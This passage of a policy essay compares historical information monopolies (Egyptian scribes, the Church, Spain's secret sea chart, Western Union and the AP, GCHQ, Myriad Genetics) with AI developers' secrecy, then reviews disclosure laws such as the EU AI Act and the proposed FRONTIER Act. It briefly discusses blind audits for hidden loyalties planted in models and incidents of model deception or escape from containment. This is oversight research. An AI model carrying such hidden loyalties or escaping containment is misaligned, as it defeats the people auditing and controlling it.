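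Access records could also expose favouritism. Suppose 40 organisations ask the administration for a model, 20 of which have publicly criticised it, and it approves 20 of the 40. With no favouritism and otherwise similar applicants, about ten critics should succeed. The chance that five or fewer would is

Σ C(20, k)² / C(40, 20) for k = 0 to 5 ≈ 0.2%

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k organisations from n. Such a result would not prove an abuse, because the critics might have had worse security. It would give a court or an inspector good reason to ask for the files, and nobody would have to publish the model's secrets to find it.

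The blind test suggested earlier for hidden flaws would also work for hidden loyalties. One team would plant loyalties in a model, and evaluators would try to find them. If the evaluators missed most of them, a clean audit would give an army little reason to trust a model it was about to adopt. Inspectors would separately need to check who can instruct a developer's internal models and whether anyone can do so without leaving a record.

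## What earlier information monopolies show

AI developers have held their present advantage for only a few years, too short to see whether it will last. Some older information monopolies are over, so historians can study what the holder withheld, who gained, how long the monopoly lasted and what ended it.

### Innis and the Egyptian scribes

Harold Innis (1949), in *The Bias of Communication*, argued that the material a society writes on affects who ends up with power. Stone and clay, which last but are hard to move, suit priests who want to preserve a tradition, while papyrus and paper, which are easy to carry, suit officials who govern a large territory. A group that masters the main material and its script can control what everyone else learns. Innis called this a monopoly of knowledge, and it involves more than keeping secrets. He thought that such a society slowly becomes too rigid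 to adapt, until people with a newer medium get around the monopoly.

Ancient Egypt was one of Innis's examples. Its rulers had to predict the Nile's floods, so a good calendar was a source of authority. Innis linked the decline of royal power after about 2540 BC to the priests' discovery of the solar year, which corrected a fault in the older calendar. Papyrus later created a profession of scribes, but the script remained hard to learn. In Innis's view, the resulting monopoly "resisted demands for change and brought the Egyptian empire to an end". Semitic peoples at the empire's edges got around the monopoly by borrowing the simplest Egyptian signs and developing an alphabet of 22 consonants that suited traders.

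Innis's facts about literacy are better supported than the conclusion he drew from them. Baines (1983), in *Literacy and ancient Egyptian society*, agrees that very few Egyptians could read and that those who could were all state officials. But he concludes that writing cannot explain why radical change failed in Egypt or why it succeeded in Greece. Innis himself could say only that the new calendar and the decline of the kings had probably coincided.

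Comor (2017), in *Ubiquitous Media and Monopolies of Knowledge*, reads Innis more cautiously, as describing tendencies rather than laws, and notes that Innis warned against using the approach to make predictions. Comor also explains that a monopoly of knowledge covers both the information people can get and how they interpret it. For example, a patient who has a genetic test result may still depend on a specialist to learn what it means.

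### The Church and the Bible

Historians have largely abandoned the popular story that the medieval Church kept the Bible in Latin and banned translations until Martin Luther and the printing press brought it to ordinary readers. Gow, in *The Contested History of a Book*, calls the story one of the most persistent inaccuracies about the Middle Ages and counts 22 printed editions in German, Low German and Dutch by 1518, four years before Luther published his New Testament.

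Some places banned reading the Bible in the vernacular, usually where a dissenting movement claimed the Bible supported it. François, in *Vernacular Bible Reading in Late Medieval and Early Modern Europe*, describes restrictions in Toulouse in 1229 and 1246, and later in England and Spain, but finds no general policy from Rome. Some bans worked badly. The Wycliffite Bible, an English translation linked to a condemned reformer, survives in more than 250 manuscripts. According to the British Academy's *How looking at Bibles as objects transforms our view of the Reformation*, that makes it the most widely copied English book of the Middle Ages, and its known owners include nuns, monks and priests.

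The Church had a strong hold on book production. *Charting the "Rise of the West"* (Buringh and van Zanden, 2009) estimated book production over thirteen centuries and found that monasteries seem to have mattered most in the early period, while universities and laypeople dominated later demand. Innis saw how much power this gave the copyists. When parchment books replaced papyrus rolls, older works had to be copied to survive, and Christian copyists neglected pagan writing, so a monastery could suppress a text simply by not copying it.

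Paper and the growth of towns and universities weakened that hold before printing arrived, but the strictest rules on reading came after printing. François writes that a papal index of 1559 banned Bibles in everyday languages unless the Inquisition gave permission, and that Italian printers continued almost undisturbed until 1567. From 1564 a layperson could apply to the local bishop or inquisitor for written permission. The Inquisition began to enforce a ban in Italy in the early 1570s, and in 1596 the pope suspended the permit system too, though much of central and western Europe soon got an exemption. Rome relaxed the rule in 1757.

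Cheap copying therefore made the Church's control seem more urgent to the authorities, who kept it up for generations in Italy and Spain, where they could enforce it.

### Spain's secret chart

In 1503 Spain set up the Casa de la Contratación, or House of Trade, in Seville to run trade with and travel to its new American territories. From 1508 its officials kept a master sea chart, the *padrón real*, which every pilot's chart was supposed to match. Sandman's *Spanish Nautical Cartography in the Renaissance* explains that the officials drew the chart on parchment so that they could correct it, and collected pilots' statements in a book to guide the corrections. As late as 1590 they kept the chart and the book in a locked box.

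Sea charts are useful only at sea, so Spain had to give copies to the people most likely to lose or sell them. In 1510 the Casa forbade pilots to give, sell or lend charts to foreigners. *Circulation and Contacts in Sixteenth Century New Cartography* (Moreno Madrid, 2021) finds that charts and information still leaked constantly from Spain and its rival Portugal. In 1502 Alberto Cantino, the Duke of Ferrara's envoy in Lisbon, paid 12 gold ducats for a map of the new discoveries, and its contents soon spread around Italy. Portugal issued its first order restricting maps in 1504.

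People also carried information in their heads. In 1536 a Portuguese official in Lisbon confiscated the papers of Andrés de Urdaneta, who had survived a disastrous Spanish expedition to the Spice Islands. Urdaneta remembered what was in them, so the Spanish ambassador decided to send him home to tell the king instead of trying to recover them. Sebastian Cabot, who had supervised Spain's pilots, later moved to England. Sandman and Ash (2018), in *Trading Expertise*, show that he brought Spanish methods of navigating by the stars, but persuaded the English to copy "a system that never existed as such". An employee who changes sides may give a rival useful knowledge without accurately describing the system they left.

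The charts were also evidence in a territorial dispute. Spain and Portugal had divided the newly discovered lands along a north-south line, but navigators could not reliably measure how far east or west they were. In about 1575 the Spanish crown told its ambassador in Lisbon to find out secretly about new Portuguese charts, because it believed the Portuguese were shortening distances to put more territory on their own side. Neither government could easily prove the other wrong, so whoever drew the chart had an advantage.

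*An Official Image of the World for the Hispanic Monarchy* (2014) records that the *padrón real*, a secret Spanish map, became a model for mapmakers across Europe. A review of *Secret Science*, María Portuondo's history of Spanish geography, describes how Philip II's secrecy gave way to publication under his son, Philip III. Spain then held most of its American empire for another two centuries, so its power there can't have depended much on hiding the map.

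### News by telegraph

In 1866 Western Union absorbed its two largest competitors and became the dominant telegraph company in the United States. It made agreements with the Associated Press (AP), an alliance of newspapers that shared the cost of gathering news. AP newspapers got low rates and good service, and in return agreed not to support rival telegraph companies. Members could also keep local competitors out of the AP.

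The news was secret only until the next morning's papers came out. But a newspaper that had to copy yesterday's news from a competitor had little to sell, so a delay of a few hours was enough to exclude it. Henry George, later a famous economist, learned this in 1869 when he tried to get telegraph news for a San Francisco newspaper that the AP had refused to serve. He started his own small news service, and Western Union changed its rates so that the service could no longer cover its costs.

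William Henry Smith, who ran the western branch of the AP, was a friend of Rutherford Hayes and helped his 1876 presidential campaign. The alliance is supposed to have won Hayes the presidency, and the legal scholar Tim Wu tells the story in *The Master Switch* (2010) as a warning about what a communications monopoly can do. Smith's help is well documented, but its effect on the result is much harder to establish. The election depended on disputed electoral votes from a few states, which a special commission awarded to Hayes by 8 votes to 7.

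Western Union was also less secure than the word monopoly suggests. In *Network Nation* (2010), the historian Richard John emphasises that American law encouraged competitors to build telegraph lines. The financier Jay Gould used rival lines to seize control of Western Union in 1881, though the company remained dominant under him. Over the following years, competing telegraph and news companies weakened its alliance with the AP. The AP's membership rules lasted far longer, allowing members to shut out local rivals until the Supreme Court found in 1945 that the rules broke competition law.

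### The code-breakers' secret invention

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. Public-key cryptography removed that need. The recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps a different key that unlocks it.

James Ellis, who worked for the British intelligence agency GCHQ, showed in January 1970 that two people could, in principle, exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974. GCHQ classified all of this work. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two researchers at Stanford University, published the general idea and a method equivalent to Williamson's. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found a method very close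 to Cocks's in 1977.

GCHQ's monopoly therefore lasted between two and seven years, depending on which step you count. It did not reveal that it had made the discoveries first until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died, but by then the secret gave it no technical advantage.

GCHQ gained little even while the monopoly lasted, partly because computers of the time were too slow to make the methods practical. The Americans got the patents, a successful company and most of the fame. The British were first with the basic methods, and popular accounts often present them as the true inventors, denied credit by secrecy, but the published work went further, notably to digital signatures. Ellis reportedly told Diffie in 1982, "You did a lot more with it than we did." By keeping its discovery from its enemies, GCHQ had also kept it from thousands of people who might have found new uses for it.

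Like the December cryptography findings, the case may make rediscovery look faster than it usually is. Historians know about it only because other people published the same idea and GCHQ later disclosed its own work on it.

### Myriad Genetics and the meaning of a test

Myriad Genetics, a company in Utah, offers the closest parallel to a frontier developer's verification data. Harmful variants of two genes, BRCA1 and BRCA2, greatly increase the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. A woman who learns she has one may decide to have her breasts or ovaries removed, so mistaking a harmless variant for a harmful one, or the reverse, is very serious.

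Myriad's founders helped find the genes, and the company began selling a test in 1996. It used its patents to make other American laboratories, including one at the University of Pennsylvania, stop offering theirs. European patent authorities narrowed its rights and many European laboratories kept testing, so the monopoly was mainly American.

In a BRCA test, a laboratory reads the DNA sequence of the genes, and then someone has to judge whether any variants, or differences from the usual sequence, are harmful. Many variants are so rare that a laboratory sees them only a few times. To classify one, scientists look at how many people with cancer carry it, whether it is inherited along with the disease in families, and how it affects the gene's protein. If they can't tell whether it is harmful, the patient is told they have a "variant of uncertain significance", which gives them little help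 in deciding about surgery.

A large collection of test results therefore makes the next result easier to interpret. Suppose one tested person in 100,000 carries a certain variant, and scientists need at least three unrelated carriers before they can begin to judge it. If *m* is the number of carriers a laboratory expects to have seen, its chance of having seen three or more is about

1 − e⁻ᵐ(1 + m + m²/2)

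If one person in 100,000 carries a genetic variant, a company that has tested a million people has a 99.7% chance of having seen at least three carriers. A new competitor with 50,000 tests has only a 1.4% chance. If ten such competitors pool their results, their chance rises to 88%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why Myriad wanted to keep its data private and why its critics wanted everyone to share.

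Until 2004 Myriad contributed variants to a public database hosted by the US National Institutes of Health. It then largely stopped and treated its growing collection as a trade secret. Robert Cook-Deegan and colleagues drew attention to the consequences in *The next controversy in genetic testing* (2013). Myriad said that only about 3% of its tests gave an uncertain result, compared with around 20% at European laboratories. Some of that gap might have come from different standards or different patients. Outsiders couldn't tell how much, because Myriad told doctors how it had classified a variant but kept the underlying database private.

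The patents made it hard for patients and their doctors to have another American laboratory read the genes again, and the secrecy made it hard to check the interpretation. In 2006 Tom Walsh, Mary-Claire King and colleagues studied 300 high-risk families who had received a negative result from commercial testing. About 12% had large deletions or rearrangements in the BRCA genes that the standard test could not detect. Myriad introduced an additional test for these changes the same year.

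In June 2013, the Supreme Court ruled that nobody could patent a naturally occurring gene. Competitors announced their own tests the same day, one priced at $995, while Myriad was charging more than $3,000. But the ruling did not require Myriad to share what it had learned while the patents kept competitors away. Legal scholars Brenda Simon and Ted Sichelman later used the term "data-generating patents" for patents that let their owner collect valuable data as customers use the invention. The owner can keep the data secret long after the patent expires.

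Myriad had a case for keeping its data private. It said it had spent about $500 million on the test and should not have to give competitors the results, much as drug companies have argued about clinical trials. It also questioned, with some reason, the quality of public databases. In 2015 its researchers compared five of them and found that they often disagreed about the same variant.

Myriad's advantage weakened because every patient had a piece of the data. Robert Nussbaum, a geneticist in San Francisco, started a project to collect copies of Myriad's reports from clinics, with the patients' names removed. The project put the classifications into ClinVar, a public database where other laboratories were also sharing theirs. In 2016 four patients complained to the US government that Myriad had not given them all their genetic data. The company handed it over but denied that the law required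 it to. Myriad has since begun submitting classifications to ClinVar itself.

A 2015 study of 1,105 people by Stephen Lincoln and colleagues suggests that Myriad's private database had by then lost much of its importance. They interpreted BRCA results using only public resources, and their reports agreed with the earlier commercial ones 99.8% of the time, though slightly more variants remained uncertain. Many of the researchers worked for Invitae, a competitor of Myriad. High overall agreement is also easy to reach when most people have either no unusual variant or a familiar one. The private data would have mattered most for the few patients with a very rare variant, and the overall agreement rate reveals little about them.

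### The five cases side by side

| Holder | What it withheld | Who gained | How long it lasted | What ended or weakened it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Church | Copies of texts, and later Bibles in everyday languages | Monasteries and clergy | Centuries for copying; about 1570 to 1757 for the ban in Italy | Paper, towns and universities; then a change of policy in Rome |
| Spain | Its master chart and pilots' copies | The crown, in trade and border disputes | About a century, with constant leaks | Spies, departing experts and a more open king |
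| Western Union and the AP | Same-day news and cheap access to the wires | Member newspapers and Western Union | A few decades; membership rules until 1945 | Competing companies, then the Supreme Court |
| GCHQ | Public-key cryptography | Almost nobody | Two to seven years as a monopoly, 27 as a secret | Independent rediscovery |
| Myriad | The evidence for classifying gene variants | Myriad | About nine years at full strength, then weaker | Competitors, and patients and clinics who pooled reports |

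Secrecy alone did not last well. Spain's charts leaked from the start, and others rediscovered GCHQ's methods within a few years. The longest exclusions also depended on the Inquisition's powers, the AP's membership rules or Myriad's patents. If AI follows the same pattern, exclusive contracts and legal rights will do more than hiding findings to keep a developer ahead.

However, five cases are too few to establish a pattern, and they are not a random sample, since each is famous partly because its secrets came out.

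### A comparison with Galileo's Church

In *Will Power Return to the Clouds?*, Torkestani and Mansouri (2025) compare the Catholic Church's treatment of Galileo with the way technology companies moderate online content. They examine how each enforces its rules, justifies its authority, excludes some people's knowledge, wins trust and meets resistance. They conclude that both centralise control and shut out marginal voices, but that the companies act faster, less visibly and worldwide. Their recommendations include an international register of AI models with a log of policy changes.

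The comparison is a useful source of questions, but its method can't show that AI companies are repeating history. It covers two cases, both involving a powerful institution suppressing other people's speech. The researchers did not look for a case in which such control failed or never developed, so almost any powerful institution would have seemed to fit. They interpreted the documents without a systematic coding scheme and compared notes to check that they agreed. A stronger study would set the criteria in advance, add cases that might contradict the theory, and have people unfamiliar with the theory apply the criteria.

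Some of the history is also unreliable. Torkestani and Mansouri call the Church of the 16th and 17th centuries medieval. They write that it declared the sun-centred theory "formally heretical" in a 1616 edict, but those words came from its theological advisers, and the public decree used milder language. They also contrast hidden algorithms with public heresy trials, although most of the Inquisition's proceedings were secret. Their account of Galileo's defeat leaves out that he got around it by publishing abroad. A Latin translation of his banned book appeared in Strasbourg in 1635, and his next major work in Leiden in 1638. This fits Innis's view that monopolies of knowledge are challenged from their margins.

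Galileo's case is a limited precedent for AI developers' secrecy because the Church suppressed his evidence and was not hiding better evidence of its own. Like content moderation, his case is about who may speak. Myriad Genetics is a better precedent for the question of who can check a private test result.

### Which features carry over to AI

Of the features of these earlier monopolies, control over checking applies best to AI developers. A doctor who received a classification from Myriad without the evidence for it was in much the same position as a member of Parliament who has METR's conclusions about Anthropic without most of the reasons for them. When Spain and Portugal disputed the dividing line, each had to rely on charts drawn by an interested party. Regulators also rely on an interested party when a developer designs and scores its own safety tests.

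AI developers' customers and regulators can also become dependent on them, as small newspapers were on the AP. Those newspapers needed the AP's reports every night, and complaining about the AP would not get them another source. A hospital that has built its software around one developer's model may be similarly stuck, and an official who relies on a company's private briefings has a reason not to offend it. But the comparison is less exact for governments, which, unlike Myriad's patients, can test released models themselves and change the law.

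AI customers could try pooling their records of a model's failures, much as people pooled records to rebuild Myriad's database. Hospitals, banks and public agencies each see some of these failures, while the developer may see far more. Pooling would make customers less dependent on the developer's account, but they would have to work quickly. A BRCA variant has the same effect for decades, whereas a developer may replace a model within months, and records of how the old one failed may reveal little about the new one.

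Other features of AI should make a monopoly harder to keep than earlier ones. GCHQ had public-key cryptography to itself for years, while Anthropic and OpenAI both found cryptographic weaknesses within recent months. This suggests a higher rediscovery rate *h* in the formula for a secret's value, although nobody knows how many findings remain with one company. Several developers also compete at the frontier, and anyone can download strong Chinese models, whereas Myriad had no comparable American competitor until its patents were invalidated. But having several companies hold the information gives no protection if they cooperate to exclude everyone else, as Western Union and the AP did.

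AI is more worrying than the earlier cases mainly because a private model can find results in many fields, including ways to build its successor. Its developer could therefore keep losing secrets and still stay ahead. Neither Spain's master chart nor GCHQ's method produced new discoveries in this way. Myriad comes closest, since each test improved its ability to interpret later ones, but it needed a steady supply of patients and learned about only a small number of genes. None of the five cases provides evidence on how an AI monopoly of this kind would end.

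## Whether disclosure requirements work

No law required Myriad Genetics to keep sharing its data. Until recently, frontier developers' disclosures were nearly all voluntary too. A disclosure requirement is a legal duty to give specified information to the public, a regulator or another specified party. Such a requirement is worth having only if developers would otherwise withhold the information and most of them would obey the law.

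### Why developers might disclose without a law

In theory, no law is needed. Grossman and Milgrom showed that sellers disclose voluntarily because buyers treat silence as bad news. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) reaches this result by assuming that disclosure costs nothing and that buyers can tell when a seller is withholding something.

Suppose five developers have safety scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10, which they could prove but buyers can't see. If all five stay silent, buyers expect the average, 50, so the developers with 90 and 70 gain by publishing. The remaining three average 30, so the developer with 50 publishes as well. The last two average 20, so the developer with 30 publishes too. Only the developer with 10 stays silent, and buyers can infer that it has the lowest score.

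The result changes if disclosure has a cost, such as staff time or profit lost to rivals who read the report. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, publishing costs 30, and buyers pay what they expect the quality to be. A developer of quality t gets t − 30 if it publishes. If everyone below t stays silent, a silent developer gets their average quality, t/2. The developer on the borderline is indifferent between the two:

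t − 30 = t/2, so t = 60

Only developers with a quality above 60 publish. A developer with a quality of 55 would get 25 by publishing and 30 by staying silent, so it stays silent even though it is better than average. If publishing costs 50 or more, no developer publishes.

*Quality Disclosure and Certification: Theory and Practice* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews a proof by Boyan Jovanovic that requiring all sellers to disclose wastes resources if they withhold information only because disclosing it is costly. But the proof covers only effects on buyers and sellers. A dangerous AI model could also harm people who never bought anything, and developers don't take their interests into account.

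Buyers also have to be suspicious enough when a developer discloses nothing. Jin, Luca and Martin tested this kind of inference in a laboratory in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to show it to another, who otherwise had to guess. The guesser earned more when the guess was accurate, and the first player earned more when it was high. First players showed high numbers and hid low ones, but many guessers were not suspicious enough of hidden numbers unless they got repeated feedback. A hospital that buys an AI model every few years gets very little feedback of that kind, though its purchasing staff may be more careful than players in a game.

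Trusting buyers make silence profitable even when disclosure is free. If half of all buyers assume that a silent developer is average, at 50, and the other half reason correctly, the borderline is

t = ½ × 50 + ½ × t/2, so t ≈ 33

The worst third of developers now stay silent, which harms only their customers. If publishing also costs 30, the borderline between silence and publishing rises from 60 to about 73.

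Even a careful buyer can't tell what a developer's silence means if the developer might have nothing to reveal. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* shows that the pressure to disclose fails when the audience doesn't know how much the speaker knows. A developer that publishes no result from testing its model for hidden loyalties may have had a bad result, or may never have run the test.

Sometimes no company in an industry wants to disclose the risks of its products. Dranove and Jin give the example of cigarette makers, none of which wanted to publicise the long-term harm of smoking, even if its own brand was less harmful than others. The safest AI developer could be in the same position if its evidence would frighten customers away from AI altogether.

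Developers' record on disclosing train-test overlap fits these doubts. *Position* obtained new information on three more models by contacting developers. Disclosure can't have been very burdensome for those three, yet it came only after someone asked.

### What clinical trials show

Medicine has the best-studied disclosure requirement, and it addressed a problem similar to the one with AI tests. A drug company could run several trials and publish only the favourable ones. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared 74 antidepressant trials in the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with what had appeared in medical journals. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and companies had published 37 of those. Of the other 36, 22 were unpublished, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and only three were published as the FDA saw them. As a result, 94% of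 the trials in the journals appeared positive, while the FDA had judged only 51% of all 74 positive.

Researchers could also be selective within a single trial. If a drug does nothing and a team measures ten unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one looks significant at the usual 5% level is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

A 1997 law led to ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry that opened in 2000. Sponsors list a trial's purpose, design and the main outcome it will measure, ideally before the first patient enrols. In 2007 Congress required sponsors of many trials to post results as well, generally within a year of collecting the main data.

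*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published later. All of the later teams, but none of the earlier ones, had registered their trials before publishing.

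In 12 of the 25 later trials, researchers found a significant benefit on a measure of heart health other than the main outcome. If they had been free to choose the main outcome after seeing their results, they might have reported about as many successes as the earlier teams. This is the strongest hint that registration made a difference.

This is still only a hint, and Kaplan and Irvin say their design can't show causation. They ruled out one rival explanation, that later drugs faced tougher competition, because about the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods (60% and 64%). They could not rule out that ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less room for a new drug to help. The institute was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials. Because every earlier trial was unregistered and every later one was registered, these data can't separate the effect of registration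 from the effects of other changes around 2000.

Funding for 18 of the 25 later trials began before 2000, so those teams registered their trials partway through. They may have privately chosen their main outcomes years earlier. If so, the registry had less effect than it seems.

Large trials often fail to show a significant benefit anyway. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that 33 of 120 very large trials, or about 28%, had a significant result in favour of the treatment. That is between Kaplan and Irvin's figures of 57% and 8%, so some of the fall they found could be due to chance in two small samples. A better study would compare trials that began in the same year, some registered in advance and some not.

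### Who obeyed, and why

Researchers have measured compliance with disclosure rules more reliably than the rules' effects. Anderson and colleagues found in 2015 that sponsors had posted results within a year for about 13% of the clinical trials probably covered by the 2007 US law. After the government tightened the rules in 2017, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre checked 4,209 trials and found that sponsors had reported results on time for 41% and, counting late reports, for 64%. In Europe, Goldacre and colleagues found in 2018 that sponsors had reported results for about half of the trials that were due. Companies had reported results for 68% of their trials, compared with 11% for universities.

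Registration of clinical trials spread much faster than reporting of their results. In 2005 leading medical journals began refusing to publish trials that had not been registered in advance, which automatically shut out researchers who didn't comply. The number of trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov grew by 73% between May and October of that year. Sponsors that failed to post results risked a fine of more than $10,000 a day, but the government had never imposed one by the time of DeVito's 2020 study.

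For AI, this suggests having disclosure rules enforced by organizations that developers depend on. Public agencies could refuse to buy a model unless its developer had registered its safety tests in advance. A developer that hadn't would lose the contract without anyone having to sue. Leaderboards could likewise refuse to list results from unregistered tests.

The trial rules seem to have done some good despite poor compliance. When Turner and colleagues repeated their study on newer antidepressants in 2022, they found companies had openly published about half of the unfavourable trials, compared with three of 36 in the original study. Like the heart study, this is a before-and-after comparison and has the same weakness, and the later group included only 15 unfavourable trials.

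### What AI developers must disclose

The table compares the European Union's AI Act and its code of practice with two state laws and the main US federal bill.

| Rule | What the public gets | What others get | Permitted redactions | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Summary of training data; summaries of safety documents where needed | Technical and safety documents and incident reports for the EU's AI Office; capabilities and limits for businesses that build on the model | Trade secrets; details that would weaken safeguards | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
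| California's SB 53 | Safety framework; report on each new model | State emergency office: incidents within 15 days, summaries of risk from internal use | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety framework; report on each new model | State officials: incidents within 72 hours | Much like California's | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Takes effect in January 2027 |
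| FRONTIER Act | Safety framework; report on each new model; redacted audit | Commerce Department: incidents within 72 hours, quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, unredacted copies | California's grounds, plus "risk-prevention mechanisms" | $1 million per violation per day | Before House committees |

A safety framework is a developer's written plan for finding and reducing catastrophic risks. American rules roughly define a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

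The EU code is voluntary, but a developer that signs can use it to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Act is unusual in giving business customers a right to information. Kalkar and colleagues cite the article that requires developers to tell companies building on their models what those companies need to know, while protecting trade secrets. A firm that built a hiring tool on one of these models would benefit directly, but an employer that bought the tool might not.

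The US Congress has not yet passed any of the main proposals. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most detailed. Its requirements depend on a developer's size, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as sent to committee by the House on 23 July.

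Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that redacts a publication would have to describe and justify the redaction, keep the redacted text for five years and send the Commerce Department an unredacted copy. These requirements are stronger than anything Anthropic offered the British MPs. But the draft is unclear about audits. One clause requires the developer to send the department the redacted audit report, and another gives officials access to the report only as redacted. Both are hard to reconcile with the general rule on unredacted copies, and a developer's lawyers could use the inconsistency to argue for withholding the full report.

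The FRONTIER Act grew out of a June discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have had a federal body license outside evaluators to audit frontier models twice a year. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that the draft could override three state laws on frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act would also override them, replacing rules already in force with federal ones that could take a year or more to start.

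Anthropic circulated a rival draft, which Politico published on 16 October. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares it with the FRONTIER Act. Both would require outside evaluators to assess developers for catastrophic risk, but under Anthropic's draft the evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. To block a dangerous model, the department would need to persuade a federal court, which would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators. *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (CNA, 2026) adds that the danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, with a toll above the thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion used in other bills.

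Although the draft is weaker in some respects, Hashim credits it with better provisions on company security, AI systems that escape containment and automated AI research. The draft seems at odds with Anthropic's public position in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which proposes that independent evaluators publish reviews of developers' risk reports and that regulators have "teeth". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company promised changes after safety advocates attacked the draft.

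The penalties differ more than the duties do, and only the EU's is likely to alarm a large developer's shareholders. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum penalty of $1 million for one violation equals about 26 minutes of revenue. Under the FRONTIER Act, a violation that lasted 30 days could cost the developer $30 million, or about 13 hours of revenue. The EU could fine it $600 million, or about 11 days of revenue.

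### The gap on AI-generated findings

None of the enacted laws in the table requires a developer to disclose a proof, a drug candidate or a flaw in other people's software. The transparency rules in the FRONTIER Act don't either, and Hashim describes no such duty in Anthropic's draft. All of these measures address the danger a model poses, and a finding is relevant under them only as a sign of that danger.

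Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December that they had found cryptographic weaknesses. Such a discovery is not a "critical safety incident" under the FRONTIER Act, which reserves the term for stolen or altered models, actual catastrophic harm, loss of control and certain kinds of deception by a model. A developer might tell the Commerce Department in its quarterly summary that its internal models could help someone attack encryption, but it would not have to name the affected algorithms, and banks would receive no notice.

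Older laws require developers to disclose some findings, but only at a later stage. Patent offices normally publish applications after 18 months, though a company can avoid this by keeping the invention secret. Companies usually have to list an AI-designed drug in the trial registry once they test it in patients, but the law exempts the earliest trials. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report a flaw in their own products once attackers are exploiting it, but this doesn't cover a flaw in someone else's product that only an AI developer knows about.

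Disclosure laws address secrecy about verification data much more effectively than secrecy about findings. Requiring developers to report software vulnerabilities to maintainers within a few days, and to the public after a repair, would cover the most dangerous undisclosed findings. It would not help mathematicians or drug companies that hope to use a private model's findings in their own work.

### The public or a regulator

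Regulators can receive information that would be unsafe to publish, but disclosing it only to them can leave others without information they need. The FDA had the results of all 74 antidepressant trials, including the unfavourable ones, and used them to decide which drugs to approve. Doctors relied on the journals when prescribing and didn't have the full results.

The FRONTIER Act would repeat some of this arrangement. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026) notes that the Act would exempt evaluators' assessment reports to the Commerce Department from freedom-of-information requests. Each year the department would give Congress and the president only anonymised totals on safety incidents. A developer that supplies a model under security-related confidentiality could also delay its public report until a wider release. If the government were the only customer, the public might never see the report. This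 exception should worry anyone who fears an alliance between a developer and the government.

Evaluation findings can be shared in different levels of detail with different audiences. Canada's industry department, ISED, suggests in *What information should AI evaluators share?* giving some detail to the public, more to trusted bodies such as governments, and full details of vulnerabilities to the developer that has to fix them. Kalkar and colleagues would also tell customers how a model performs in their own setting and give standards writers anonymous patterns from many evaluations. The public would still get a statement of each result and its limits.

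This seems better than a choice between publishing everything and telling only officials, but only if someone other than the developer decides which facts belong in which version. Kalkar and colleagues propose an arbitration authority that would make the final decision on evaluators' requests for access. They borrow part of the idea from the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms that object to a researcher's data request to propose an alternative. An arbitrator could also rule on redactions, which the developer would otherwise decide for itself.

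### Now or later

Developers need to report incidents quickly because other developers may have the same flaw. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline would serve that purpose better than California's 15-day deadline. Early reports will contain more mistakes, but the bill sensibly allows corrections.

A year's delay in publishing test results makes sense in medicine, where doctors may prescribe a drug for decades, but an AI developer may replace a model within months, making results that late nearly useless. Developers should therefore publish results when they release a model, or soon after testing if they use the model only internally. They can wait much longer to disclose training methods, because outsiders rarely need them to judge current risk and rivals would gain the most from them.

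The most useful deadline is one that requires developers to register a test before running it. Advance registration exposes failed attempts and lets outsiders know which results the developer should have, which restores the pressure to disclose that Milgrom described. If a developer registers a test for hidden loyalties with results due in March and nothing appears that month, readers can fairly assume the worst. The developer could deposit a sealed copy of any sensitive details and publish only the rest.

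### Raw data or a summary

People use simple summaries, but a summary that is easy to read doesn't necessarily make anyone safer. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to post letter grades for hygiene in their windows, and Jin and Leslie reported that hospital admissions for food poisoning then fell by about a fifth. In 2019, however, Daniel Ho and colleagues reanalysed the case with more data and found no convincing effect on illness. A salmonella outbreak before the grades began had made the later fall look like a result of the grades.

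For AI, a short summary is especially risky because developers write it themselves. In August, for example, Anthropic made a misleading statement that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of 2. The FRONTIER Act would forbid a developer to knowingly "convey a false impression" in its report on a new model. This is a good rule, but it might not have applied to Anthropic's statement, which was about the pace of internal research rather than a particular release. The bill also excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

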